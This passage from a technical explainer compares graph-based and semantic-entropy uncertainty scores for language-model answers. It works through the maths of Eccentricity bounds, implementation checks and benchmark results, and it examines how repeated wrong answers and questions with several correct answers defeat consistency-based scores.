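This equality is no accident of the invented numbers. The square of the question-level Ecc always lies between k − 1 and k, whatever the similarities. The proof is a derivation from the definition rather than an experimental finding:

1. Each of the k eigenvectors has length 1, so the squares of all the coordinates add up to k before centring.
2. Subtracting a column's mean a lowers that column's sum of squares by ma². Over all columns, the reduction is m(a_1² + … + a_k²).
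3. Let e be the list with 1/√m in all m places, which also has length 1. Its dot product with an eigenvector is √m times the eigenvector's mean.
4. The reduction is therefore the sum of the squared dot products of e with k perpendicular directions. Such a sum can't be negative, and it can't exceed the squared length of e, which is 1.

Hence k − 1 ≤ U² ≤ k. The actual range is even narrower. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0 is always among those kept, and its entries are proportional to √d_i, so it points in nearly the same direction as e when the degrees are similar. Every degree lies between 1 and m. For five answers, the Pólya–Szegő inequality then puts the reduction at no less than 0.854, which leaves these possible values:

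| k | Lowest possible U | Upper limit on U |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.071 |
| 3 | 1.414 | 1.465 |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.774 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

The value of Ecc thus depends almost entirely on how many eigenvalues lie below the cutoff. Moving the cutoff past an eigenvalue makes U jump, and moving it between two eigenvalues does nothing. A gradual change in the similarities has the same effect. Suppose that four of five answers have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and that the fifth becomes less and less similar to them. With a cutoff of 0.9, the scores are:

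| Similarity of the fifth answer to the others | Deg | EigV | k | Ecc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.160 | 1.19 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.192 | 1.24 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0.224 | 1.29 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.384 | 1.86 | 2 | 1 |

Deg and EigV rise steadily. Ecc jumps to 1 between 0.7 and 0.6, values that two wordings of the same answer could have. It stays at 1 down to 0.1, where the fifth answer clearly means something else.

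A jump can even raise the uncertainty when answers become more alike. In the Olympia example, "Olympia, Greece" has similarities of 0.7 and 0.6 to the two short answers, which have a similarity of 0.3 to each other. The largest eigenvalue is 0.902, just above the cutoff, so k is 2 and U is 1.00. Raising the similarity between the short answers from 0.30 to 0.32 lowers that eigenvalue to 0.898, so k becomes 3 and U rises to 1.41. Deg correctly falls, from 0.311 to 0.307.

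Ecc isn't exactly a whole-number count, because the remainder above k − 1 varies between questions. When k is 1, for example, U² is the variance of the √d_i values, divided by the mean degree. This value is 0 if all the answers are equally well connected and grows as some become more isolated. The remainder breaks ties that NumSet would leave. A ranking measure such as AUROC uses even the smallest differences, so the steps in Ecc harm a ranking less than they harm a fixed threshold.

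### Checking an implementation of eccentricity

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) state in *Uncertainty in Language Models* that Ecc lies between 0 and 1. The bound shows that, with the definition above, this can be true only when k is 1, or when k is 2 and U is exactly 1. In Case A, Ecc is greater than 1.

They write the score as the 2-norm of a list of vectors, which a programmer could misread as the 2-norm of a matrix. The matrix 2-norm, also called the spectral norm, measures the greatest stretch in any single direction. After centring, at least k − 1 perpendicular directions have a stretch of exactly 1 and none has more, so this norm is 1 for every question where k is at least 2. The definition requires the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and LM-Polygraph's documentation specifies that norm. However, the documentation associates a lower norm with greater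 uncertainty, which reverses the direction of the score.

Omitting the cutoff is just as damaging. With all m eigenvectors, the list e lies within the space they span, so the reduction is exactly 1 and U is √(m − 1) for every question. Every answer is also the same distance from the centre, √(1 − 1/m). The formula Kumar and colleagues printed in their study of sentence diagrams includes all the eigenvectors, so it would give 3 for every sentence with ten candidates. Their code presumably applied a cutoff, since they report that Ecc's performance fell more steeply than that of the other scores as the number of candidates rose.

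A quick test is to run the program on case A with a cutoff of 0.9. It should return √2 for the question and distances of 0.365 and 0.894 for the answers. The signs of the coordinates may differ from those in the table, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

### Why both scores usually rank the answers alike

With hard groups, an answer's distance from the centre depends only on the size of its group. This is also a derivation from the definition. The eigenvalue 0 occurs once per group, and its eigenvectors can be chosen so that each has the value 1/√n on one group of size n and 0 elsewhere. (Another choice would rotate the points without changing any distance.)

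An answer in a group of n then has the coordinate 1/√n for its own group and 0 for every other. The mean of the column for a group of size h is √h/m. The squared distance is therefore

(1/√n − √n/m)² + the sum of h/m² over the other groups.

Expanding the square gives 1/n − 2/m + n/m². The group sizes add up to m, so n/m² and the terms for the other groups add up to 1/m. What remains is

distance = √(1/n − 1/m).

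For five answers, the two confidence scores compare as follows:

| Size of the answer's group | Deg confidence | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.548 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.224 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

Answers in larger groups always have a higher Deg confidence and a shorter Ecc distance, so both scores rank the answers in the same order. This also holds across questions if each has the same number of answers, m. With hard similarity and a fixed m, the answer-level versions of Deg and Ecc therefore have identical AUROCs.

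At the question level, Deg still depends on the group sizes, but Ecc does not. Multiplying each group's squared distance by the group's size gives 1 − n/m, and these terms sum to k − 1 over the k groups. Ecc is therefore √(NumSet − 1), which ranks questions exactly as NumSet does.

The distances in soft cases A and B also match this table, because all within-group similarities are equal and so are all between-group similarities. The three eigenvectors below the cutoff therefore depend only on group membership. Raising the similarity between different cities from 0.1 to 0.3 would leave every distance unchanged but lower the Deg uncertainty of case A from 0.552 to 0.44.

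Ecc distances shrink as the sample grows, even when the shares stay the same. If case A had twenty answers split 12/4/4, a Canberra answer would be 0.183 from the centre instead of 0.365. Its Deg confidence would fall only from 0.56 to 0.53. A threshold on Deg confidence is therefore easier to reuse at a different sample size, though it still needs testing.

### When they rank the answers differently

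With soft similarities, the wording of the answers can matter more than the number that agree. Suppose a model gives Canberra in three long sentences that have a similarity of only 0.5 to each other, and "Sydney" twice in identical form. Answers about different cities have a similarity of 0.1:

| Score | Canberra | Sydney | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deg confidence | 0.44 | 0.46 | Sydney |
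| Ecc distance, cutoff 0.7 | 0.365 | 0.548 | Canberra |
| Ecc distance, cutoff 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.548 | Sydney |

Deg ranks two answers that match perfectly slightly above three that match loosely. With a cutoff of 0.7, Ecc treats the long sentences as one group and ranks the majority first. The eigenvectors that separate those sentences have eigenvalues of 0.773, so a cutoff of 0.9 includes them and places the sentences far apart, as if each were a separate answer.

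Ecc can therefore correct for loose wording, but only if the cutoff falls between the eigenvalues that separate meanings and the ones that separate wordings. In the Olympia example, a small change in the similarity between the two short answers removes the ranking. When that similarity is 0.30, the distances from the centre are 0.099 for "Olympia, Greece", 0.656 for "Olympia" and 0.749 for "Greece", the same order as under Deg. At 0.32, all three eigenvalues fall below the cutoff, and every answer is 0.816 from the centre.

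### Choosing between EigV, Deg and Ecc

In practice, the three scores rank questions about equally well. In Lin and colleagues' TriviaQA results for LLaMA, Deg had an AUARC of 85.27, EigV 85.01 and Ecc 84.66. These differences are tiny compared with the improvement of more than 23 points over random ranking.

Such a small lead can depend on how the researchers grade the answers. Huang and colleagues tested several uncertainty scores, including all three, on TriviaQA with GPT-3.5-turbo. They counted an answer as correct if its Rouge-L overlap with the reference reached a threshold, and the scores' relative AUROCs changed drastically as they varied that threshold. The negative log-likelihood of an answer, a white-box score, looked worse than the others at thresholds below 0.2 but was the best above 0.8.

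They propose the rank-calibration error, which tests a score without any such threshold. It tests whether the average quality of answers falls as uncertainty rises, and compares each uncertainty level's rank with the rank of the average quality at that level. On the same model and questions, the error was higher for Ecc than for negative log-likelihood. The steps in Ecc might contribute, but the comparison doesn't isolate them from other causes, such as errors by the NLI model.

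Newer models give a similar picture. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested GPT-4.1 and four open-weight models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the implementations in LM-Polygraph. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One version has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several, and the third is too vague to answer without clarification. For the vague version, GPT-5 marked a response as correct only if it asked for clarification. These are the average prediction–rejection ratios, where 0 is random ranking and 1 is perfect, for rejecting up to 75% of the responses:

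| Questions | NumSet | EigV | Deg | Ecc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.448 | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.553 |
| Several correct answers | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.394 | 0.415 |
| One correct answer, mixed with vague questions | 0.336 | 0.427 | 0.372 | 0.397 |
| All three kinds | 0.308 | 0.392 | 0.336 | 0.380 |

EigV performs best in every row. Deg and Ecc are nearly equal on questions with one correct answer, but Deg drops more on the other sets, where it does worse than Ecc. But in Lin and colleagues' TriviaQA results, Deg did slightly better than both. No score is best everywhere, and the type of question affects the results more than the choice among these three scores.

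Ecc and NumSet both mostly count groups, but the table shows a gap between them. NumSet depends on yes-or-no verdicts for single pairs, so one wrong verdict can add a group. Ecc determines k from eigenvalues that combine all the similarities, and the small remainder orders questions with the same k. Both features probably help Ecc, although the experiment doesn't test either separately.

EigV and Deg are better starting points than Ecc for deciding whether to answer a question, because neither needs a cutoff and both change gradually with the similarities. Deg is the easiest to explain and to correct for sample size. EigV is worth testing first if many questions are vague or have several correct answers.

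Deg is the sensible default for choosing one of the sampled answers, which EigV can't do. Deg had a small advantage over Ecc in the answer-level results for LLaMA on TriviaQA and requires no eigenvectors. Ecc is worth considering when correct answers vary a lot in wording and the user has enough marked questions to tune the cutoff. If Ecc uses two or three eigenvectors, the user can also plot the answers by their coordinates and see which ones form a group, which makes it easier to find the pairs that the NLI model misjudged.

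## How the graph scores compare with semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses the same groups of answers as NumSet but also depends on how likely each group is. It has white-box and black-box forms, and published comparisons with the graph scores use both.

### The two forms

Each form sorts the sampled answers by meaning and computes

SE = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where the sum runs over the groups and p_c is the probability that the model gives an answer with meaning c. The score is 0 if all the answers share a meaning, and log k if there are k equally likely meanings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

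The likelihood-weighted form estimates p_c from token probabilities. *Generating with Confidence* defines p_c as the total probability of all the answers with that meaning. A program can't list every possible answer, but it can add up the probabilities of the ones it sampled and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. Suppose the model assigned these (invented) probabilities to the answers in case A:

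| Answer | Probability | Group total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.40 | | |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.08 | | |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| "Sydney" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "Melbourne" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The likelihood-weighted entropy is 0.69. The full sentence adds little probability to its group because every extra token multiplies its probability by a number below 1. A text that the model produces twice should count only once toward the total, since its probability already reflects how often the model produces it.

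Discrete semantic entropy replaces these probabilities with each group's share of the sample, so it requires only text. Wang and Zhang use this form. For the two examples it gives

Case A: −(0.6 log 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.950
Case B: −(2 × 0.4 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 1.055

The highest possible value for five answers is log 5, or 1.609. Like Deg, the discrete form gives the tie in case B a higher uncertainty than the majority in case A.

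Neither form of semantic entropy scores individual answers. With discrete entropy, the natural confidence score for an answer is the fraction of sampled answers in its group, which equals the Deg confidence under hard similarity.

### One family of formulas

With hard similarity and clear-cut groups, every score depends only on the group shares:

| Score | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
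| NumSet and EigV | k | 3 | 3 |
| Question-level Ecc | √(k − 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | −Σ p log p | 0.950 | 1.055 |
| Deg | 1 − Σ p² | 0.56 | 0.64 |

These formulas are closely related to the Rényi entropies, a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

H_α = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

At order 0, every group contributes p⁰ = 1, so H_0 is the logarithm of NumSet. At order 1, the formula becomes 0/0, but differentiating the numerator and denominator gives the limit −Σ p log p, which is the semantic entropy. At order 2, H_2 is −log Σ p², so Deg equals 1 − e^(−H_2) and ranks questions in the same order as H_2.

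A higher order gives rare meanings less weight. A group with a share of 0.1 adds 1 to the sum at order 0 but only 0.01 at order 2. Raising e to the power of each entropy puts them all on the same scale, as an effective number of meanings:

| | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 | 2.59 | 2.27 |
| Case B | 3 | 2.87 | 2.78 |

The entropy never rises as the order increases, so if a program computes all three scores from the same hard groups, semantic entropy must lie between −log(1 − Deg) and log NumSet. This is a quick way to test the program. For case A, the limits are 0.82 and 1.10.

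### When the rankings differ

Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways:

| Split | NumSet | Discrete semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.32 |
| 3/2 | 2 | 0.673 | 0.48 |
| 3/1/1 | 3 | 0.950 | 0.56 |
| 2/2/1 | 3 | 1.055 | 0.64 |
| 2/1/1/1 | 4 | 1.332 | 0.72 |
| 1/1/1/1/1 | 5 | 1.609 | 0.80 |

Entropy and Deg rank the seven possible splits of five answers in the same order. With five answers per question and the same hard groups, they therefore have the same AUROC and AUARC on any dataset. NumSet never reverses this order, but it gives some splits the same score.

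With six answers, Deg gives the same score to some splits that entropy scores differently, such as 3/3 and 4/1/1. Seven is the smallest number of answers for which the two scores can rank splits in opposite orders. For example, a 5/1/1 split has a higher entropy than a 4/3 split (0.796 against 0.683) but a lower Deg (0.45 against 0.49).

With ten answers, the three scores can produce three different rankings:

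| Split | NumSet | Discrete semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 8/1/1 | 3 | 0.639 | 0.34 |
| 7/1/1/1 | 4 | 0.940 | 0.48 |

NumSet treats 5/5 as the least uncertain of the three and Deg treats it as the most uncertain. Entropy puts it in the middle.

The best order depends on what the user does next. Someone who publishes the most common answer cares about the chance that it is wrong. If an answer's share of the samples is a fair estimate of its chance of being right, the chance of error is one minus the largest share, or 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three rows. Deg gives the same order here, but not always. A 6/1/1/1/1 split has a higher Deg than a 5/5 split (0.60 against 0.50), even though its most common answer is less likely to be wrong (0.4 against 0.5). One minus the highest answer-level confidence therefore suits this policy better, as in Wang and Holmes's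 account of expected loss.

Entropy is more relevant to a user who must find out which meaning is right. Suppose one of the sampled meanings is correct and the user can ask an expert yes-or-no questions. A 5/5 split takes one question, while a 7/1/1/1 split takes 1.5 on average if the user asks about the most common meaning first. Entropy is only a rough guide to the number of questions, though, because an 8/1/1 split has lower entropy than 5/5 but takes more questions, 1.2 on average. NumSet suits a user who shows a reviewer one example of each meaning, since it equals the number of examples the reviewer must read.

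Errors by the NLI model are another reason to give small groups less weight. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the model wrongly separates one, the result is a 9/1 split. NumSet is then 2, the same as for a real 5/5 disagreement. Entropy is 0.325, which is 47% of its value for a 5/5 split, and Deg is 0.18, which is 36% of its 5/5 value.

Deg's ranking is therefore a sensible default for deciding whether to publish an answer. A rare alternative answer may still be a useful warning in some applications, and users can test this on questions whose answers have been marked.

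### Three differences in one comparison

Experiments usually compare semantic entropy with a graph score computed from soft similarities. The two scores can differ in the type of similarity, the formula, and whether they use token probabilities, all at the same time.

| Score | Similarity | Formula | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumSet | hard | number of groups | no |
| Discrete semantic entropy | hard | logarithms of shares | no |
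| Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy | hard | logarithms of probabilities | yes |
| Deg with hard similarity | hard | squares of shares | no |
| Deg, as usually computed | soft | average dissimilarity | no |
| EigV, as usually computed | soft | eigenvalues | no |

Comparing the two forms of semantic entropy isolates the effect of token probabilities. Comparing discrete entropy with hard Deg isolates the effect of the formula, and comparing hard Deg with soft Deg isolates the effect of the similarity measure. A user with stored samples can run all three comparisons without generating new answers.

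*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to think about what each score can detect. It describes four places to observe a language model's uncertainty: the updates made by its individual components, its internal state, its token probabilities, and the distribution over the meanings of its answers. Each can be calculated from the one before, but not necessarily the other way round, so each step can lose information but cannot add any.

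Moving from wording to meaning requires an outside judge of whether two texts mean the same thing, such as an NLI model. This step discards the wording and keeps only the meaning that the judge recognises. It helps with opinion questions where the model phrases one view in many ways, which spreads the token probabilities widely. Liang and colleagues warn that the result is only as faithful as the judge.

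The same reasoning applies within the answer graph. Any score computed from the group sizes gives the same value to two graphs with the same group sizes, whatever else differs between them. Any score computed from the total of W has the same problem with two graphs that share a total. Here are four graphs of five answers, with hard groups formed at a threshold of 0.5:

| Similarities | Discrete semantic entropy | Deg | EigV |
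|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.950 | 0.552 | 2.50 |
| 0.31 for every pair | 1.609 | 0.552 | 2.23 |
| 0.55 for every pair | 0 | 0.360 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 for every pair | 0 | 0.008 | 1.01 |

Deg gives the same score to a clear majority and to five loosely related answers, because the total of W is the same in the first two rows. Entropy differs between those rows but not between the last two, where the answers barely match in one and are almost identical in the other. EigV gives all four graphs different scores, although it ranks the first two in the opposite order to entropy. However, EigV usually misses differences that leave the degrees unchanged, and the question-level Ecc reflects little more than the number of groups.

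The graph doesn't use token probabilities. Semantic entropy can use them, but it estimates the entropy of the same distribution over meanings with or without them. Liang and colleagues ask separately whether an observation contains enough information and how efficiently a program can estimate the uncertainty from it. In those terms, token probabilities should mainly make the estimate more efficient, so they should matter most when there are few samples.

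### Few samples or many

The experiments in *Generating with Confidence* fit that expectation. They date from 2023 and compare likelihood-weighted semantic entropy with Deg on soft entailment similarity, so all three differences are present. These are AUARCs, in percent, for predicting the expected accuracy of each question:

| Questions and model | Score | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
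| TriviaQA, LLaMA 2 | Semantic entropy | 93.34 | 93.60 | 93.86 | 93.99 |
| | Deg | 88.81 | 90.91 | 92.40 | 93.05 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | Semantic entropy | 77.68 | 78.25 | 78.72 | 78.83 |
| | Deg | 77.00 | 78.85 | 80.49 | 81.50 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | Semantic entropy | 77.53 | 78.44 | 78.99 | 79.15 |
| | Deg | 79.86 | 82.47 | 84.27 | 85.27 |

Semantic entropy improves by less than 2 points as the number of answers rises from three to 20, while Deg improves by 4 to 5.5. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset for which Lin and colleagues had token probabilities, semantic entropy had the higher AUARC in seven with three answers, five with five, three with ten, and one with 20. Some of these leads are tiny, such as 0.03 points for OPT on Natural Questions with 20 answers.

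This is probably because a small sample gives only a crude estimate of each group's share of the answers. With three answers, a group's share can only be a third, two-thirds or 1, whereas token probabilities can show that one answer was much more likely than the others even if each appeared once. With more samples, the shares become more accurate and the advantage of using token probabilities shrinks.

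This explains why the gap narrows, but not why Deg usually ends up ahead. Its lead may come from soft similarity or from its different formula. The results for NumSet suggest that the reason varies by dataset. NumSet and semantic entropy both start from hard groups, so soft similarity can't explain the difference between them. On CoQA with LLaMA and 20 answers, NumSet has an AUARC of 67.58, semantic entropy 78.83 and Deg 81.50, so semantic entropy achieves most of Deg's improvement over NumSet without soft similarity. On TriviaQA with the same model, NumSet has 78.78, semantic entropy 79.15 and Deg 85.27. Weighting the groups by probability adds almost nothing there, so Deg's lead must come from something else.

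The exception, LLaMA 2 on TriviaQA, may be partly due to that model's lower sampling temperature, which leaves less disagreement for Deg to measure. Temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, because with 20 answers Deg leads by about 1 point for LLaMA 2 on the other two datasets.

Someone who has token probabilities but can sample only three answers should therefore start with likelihood-weighted entropy. With 20 answers, there is little reason to prefer it to Deg. The program should use token probabilities computed at the sampling temperature. Otherwise the two forms of semantic entropy estimate the entropy of different distributions, and extra samples won't make them converge to the same value.

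### Newer models and the discrete form

A more recent benchmark by Wang and Zhang (June 2026) tests 24 black-box methods, including discrete semantic entropy and the graph scores, on 500 questions from each dataset. The four models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a version of DeBERTa-v3-large compared the answers.

The five sampled answers served only to compute the scores. The answer that GPT-5.1 marked as right or wrong came from a separate run at a temperature of 0.1. Every sampling method had to judge the same answers, about 70% of which were right, so differences in accuracy can't explain differences in AUROC. These are the AUROCs, in percent, averaged over the four models:

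| Questions | Discrete semantic entropy | EigV | Ecc | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.8 | 78.7 | 76.9 | 78.3 |
| HotpotQA | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| CoQA | 73.3 | 75.0 | 76.1 | 76.2 |
| All three | 76.1 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 78.2 |

Deg beats semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, EigV in ten and Ecc in eight. The exception for Deg is DeepSeek-V3.2 on TriviaQA, where Deg scores 71.9 and semantic entropy scores 72.8.

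The individual results are imprecise. GPT-5-mini gets about 95% of the 500 CoQA questions right, which leaves around 25 wrong answers. Each wrong answer then accounts for about 4 points of AUROC, more than Deg's 2.5-point lead there. The consistency across the 12 combinations is better evidence than any single lead, although the results are not independent because the models answered the same sets of questions.

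With five answers, entropy and Deg rank all possible hard splits in the same order, so Deg's lead of 2.1 points can't come from using squares instead of logarithms. It can't come from token probabilities either, because neither score uses them. The lead must therefore come from replacing yes-or-no judgments with soft similarities.

One-way entailment is probably part of the reason. Wang and Zhang group two answers only if each entails the other, so an answer and a more specific version of it can count as unrelated meanings. The soft graph still gives them a moderate similarity.

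Two other comparisons in the same results help put the 2.1 points in context. Semantic embedding uncertainty averages the dissimilarity over all pairs of answers, as Deg does, but measures it with the cosine similarity of text embeddings. Its average AUROC is 76.5, so using an NLI model instead of embeddings adds 1.6 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that embeddings place two answers close together even if they conflict on a name or a date. Summarising the soft entailment graph with Deg instead of EigV adds only 0.6 points. Kernel language entropy, a spectral entropy on a similar graph, reaches 78.1, practically the same as Deg.

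Wang and Zhang print a formula for Ecc that averages the answers' distances from the centre, while the original formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances. The averaged version gives 0.577 for case A and 0.617 for case B, so it does distinguish a majority from a tie. Their AUROC for Ecc may therefore not apply to software that uses the original formula.

Wang and Zhang tested semantic entropy, but not the graph scores, on the fourth dataset, TruthfulQA in multiple-choice format. Semantic entropy's average AUROC was 69.2, far below the 85.8 of a method that has the model argue for every option before it states its confidence. Deg would be unlikely to do better than entropy here, because the similarity between two chosen options is either 1 or 0, and with five answers per question the two scores would then rank the questions identically.

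### What the scores cost

Wang and Zhang rate computation only as low, medium or high, and they rate semantic entropy and all the graph scores "medium". In their setup, each method needs six answers from the model per question, five to compare and one to judge. Semantic entropy can need fewer NLI comparisons, but this makes little difference when the model writes out its reasoning in every response.

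Other methods in the benchmark show what the same budget could buy:

| Method | Computation | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities for several candidate answers, asked once | low to medium | 77.1 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | medium | 76.1 |
| Deg | medium | 78.2 |
| Discussion among ten agents | high | 78.7 |
| SteerConf | medium | 82.6 |

The first method asks the model to list candidate answers, along with "None of the above", and give them probabilities that add up to 1. It did better than semantic entropy with a single response. The discussion method has five agents propose answers and five others evaluate them, but it improved on Deg by only half a point.

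SteerConf had the highest average of all the methods on these three datasets. It asks the question several times with instructions that push the model towards more or less caution. It then multiplies the average stated confidence by one factor for how stable that confidence is and another for how often the most common answer appears. The comparison with Deg isn't exact, because SteerConf also selects a different final answer, and its answers were right 71.6% of the time instead of 69.6%. SteerConf was also too cautious with GPT-5-mini, whose stated confidence on CoQA was far below its accuracy. Stated confidence and agreement between samples seem to provide partly different information, so a user who can adjust the prompt has more to gain from adding stated confidence to Deg than from replacing Deg with semantic entropy.

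## When agreement among answers misleads

Semantic entropy and the graph scores both rely on a model's answers disagreeing more when the model is wrong. This happens often enough for the scores to be useful, but a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly or give different answers that are all correct.

### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" five times in the same words. Every entry of W is 1, so NumSet and EigV are 1, while Deg, Ecc and discrete semantic entropy are 0. Five answers of "Canberra", the correct answer, would give the same matrix. W records only which answers match each other, so any score computed from W alone is the same whether the answers are right or wrong.

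In their 2026 position paper, Chen and colleagues criticize the whole field on these grounds. They argue that the main uncertainty methods for language models are unsupervised clustering, which sorts items into groups without labels to show which groups are correct. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while EigV does so implicitly because it uses the same eigenvalues as spectral clustering. They compare such scores to the silhouette coefficient, which measures how tightly the items in a cluster sit together but not whether the cluster means anything. On this view, a low score shows only that the model is consistent.

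The paper extends the argument to P(true), a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability it gives to the word "True". The evidence is a plot in which the model's internal states form separate clusters for high and low P(true). This part is less convincing, since an accurate judgment of truth could produce the same clusters.

The criticism also applies to scores that don't cluster answers. Deg is a plain average that forms no groups, and it misses repeated errors just as EigV does, because both scores use only the model's own output as evidence.

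### How far consistency predicts correctness

Chen and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty scores should measure the model's own confidence. On this view, if the model is confident in a wrong answer, a score that shows high confidence is working properly and the fault lies in the model. They accept the distinction between confidence and correctness but reply that such a score is little use as a safeguard. They add that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC against correct answers, which makes sense only if the scores are supposed to track correctness.

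The other objection is that consistency predicts correctness well enough in practice, as the AUROCs in earlier sections suggest. Their reply is that easy cases, where the model is visibly unsure of its mistakes, dominate these averages. A small calculation shows how both sides can be right. The figures are invented:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets right | 80% | 95% |
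| All five samples agree, when it is right | 90% | 98% |
| All five samples agree, when it is wrong | 30% | 80% |
| Chance of being right, given full agreement | 92% | 96% |

When all the sampled answers agree, the weaker model's chance of error falls from 20% to about 8%. The stronger model's falls only from 5% to 4%, because most of its remaining errors are repeated across samples. The user can't lower either rate further by tightening the threshold, since full agreement already gives the lowest possible uncertainty score.

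In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) give evidence that real models move in this direction. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all have the same meaning as that answer. At a higher temperature, some of these samples might have differed. They counted such errors on SciQ and TriviaQA for nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

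They then tested how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from right answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | SciQ, self-consistent | SciQ, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.91 |

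The low figures follow largely from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all the samples for a wrong answer agree, its entropy is at or near the minimum, so it can tie with a right answer's entropy but rarely exceed it. The same must be true of NumSet and the other scores with hard similarity. Methods that don't compare samples also did worse, which is more telling. P(true) scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on inconsistent errors, but between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. Even the score of a classifier trained on the model's internal states dropped by 6 to 14 points.

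These results support the reply about averages. If both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. With the TriviaQA figures for Llama 3.1 8B, it would be 0.88 if a tenth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were. The same score can therefore work well on one model and less well on a more accurate successor if a larger share of the successor's errors are self-consistent.

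### What helps against repeated errors

Since the missing information isn't in W, it has to come from somewhere else. A second model is one source. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. (Part of the reason may be that the larger model simply makes fewer errors.)

Tan and colleagues use this by giving the answer to a second model, the verifier, and training a small classifier on the verifier's internal states. They combine its output with that of a similar classifier for the original model. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The verifier can work nearly as well alone. On SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.825 with the original model's states, 0.874 with those of Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.879 with both. The answering model can therefore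 be a commercial one that shows only text, provided the user can run an open verifier and has answers marked right or wrong to train on.

A simpler option, which they didn't test, is to put answers from two models in one graph. If one model says "Sydney" five times and the other says "Canberra" five times, hard similarity gives an EigV of 2 and a Deg of 0.5. The user then knows that at least one model is wrong, but not which one to believe.

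Chen and colleagues recommend checking individual claims against search engines, databases or theorem provers. They also want scores tested differently, for example by measuring the share of errors a score catches when it falsely flags fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This test needs well over 1,000 right answers, and a graph score will catch practically no errors repeated across samples at that setting. A more direct test is to grade a few hundred answers on which all the samples agreed and count the wrong ones, which gives the error rate left at the strictest threshold.

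They also propose conformal prediction, which turns a score into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A score that assigns high confidence to wrong answers needs larger sets to reach that probability, so large sets are a sign of this problem. But if the model only ever answers "Sydney", no set of its sampled answers can include "Canberra", however large the set.

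### Questions with several right answers

A model asked to name any Australian city might answer Sydney, Perth, Hobart, Darwin and Cairns, all of which are correct. If each pair of different cities has a similarity of 0.1, Deg is 0.72 and EigV is 3.57, the same as for five different guesses at the capital.

An unclear question can have the opposite effect. If someone asks when "the team" won the championship, the model may answer for the same team and give the same year every time. The similarities in W are then high, even though the model has no information about which team the user meant.

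Goloburda and colleagues designed their sets of three related questions to separate these effects. Each set began as a question with several correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote this question once so that only one of the answers was correct, and once so that any one of them would be enough (for example, "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). It then removed a necessary detail from the single-answer version to make the vague version. Graduate students checked and edited the results.

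Like the graph scores, semantic entropy and the model's stated confidence did worse on the open and vague versions. Semantic entropy's prediction–rejection ratio fell from 0.589 on questions with one answer to 0.429 on those with several, about as much as EigV's did. The ratio for confidence that the model stated in words fell from 0.611 to 0.262, although it held up for GPT-4.1.

Three of the five models got more of the several-answer questions right than of the single-answer ones, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 68.6% to 76.3%. EigV's ratio fell by only 0.07 for that model and 0.06 for Gemma 3 12B. The average over all five models implies that it fell by about 0.22 on average for the other three. A model that knows more of the valid answers may spread its samples over more of them, and EigV would then penalise it for knowing more. But GPT-4.1 gave only 44 wrong answers to the several-answer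 questions, so its result is imprecise.

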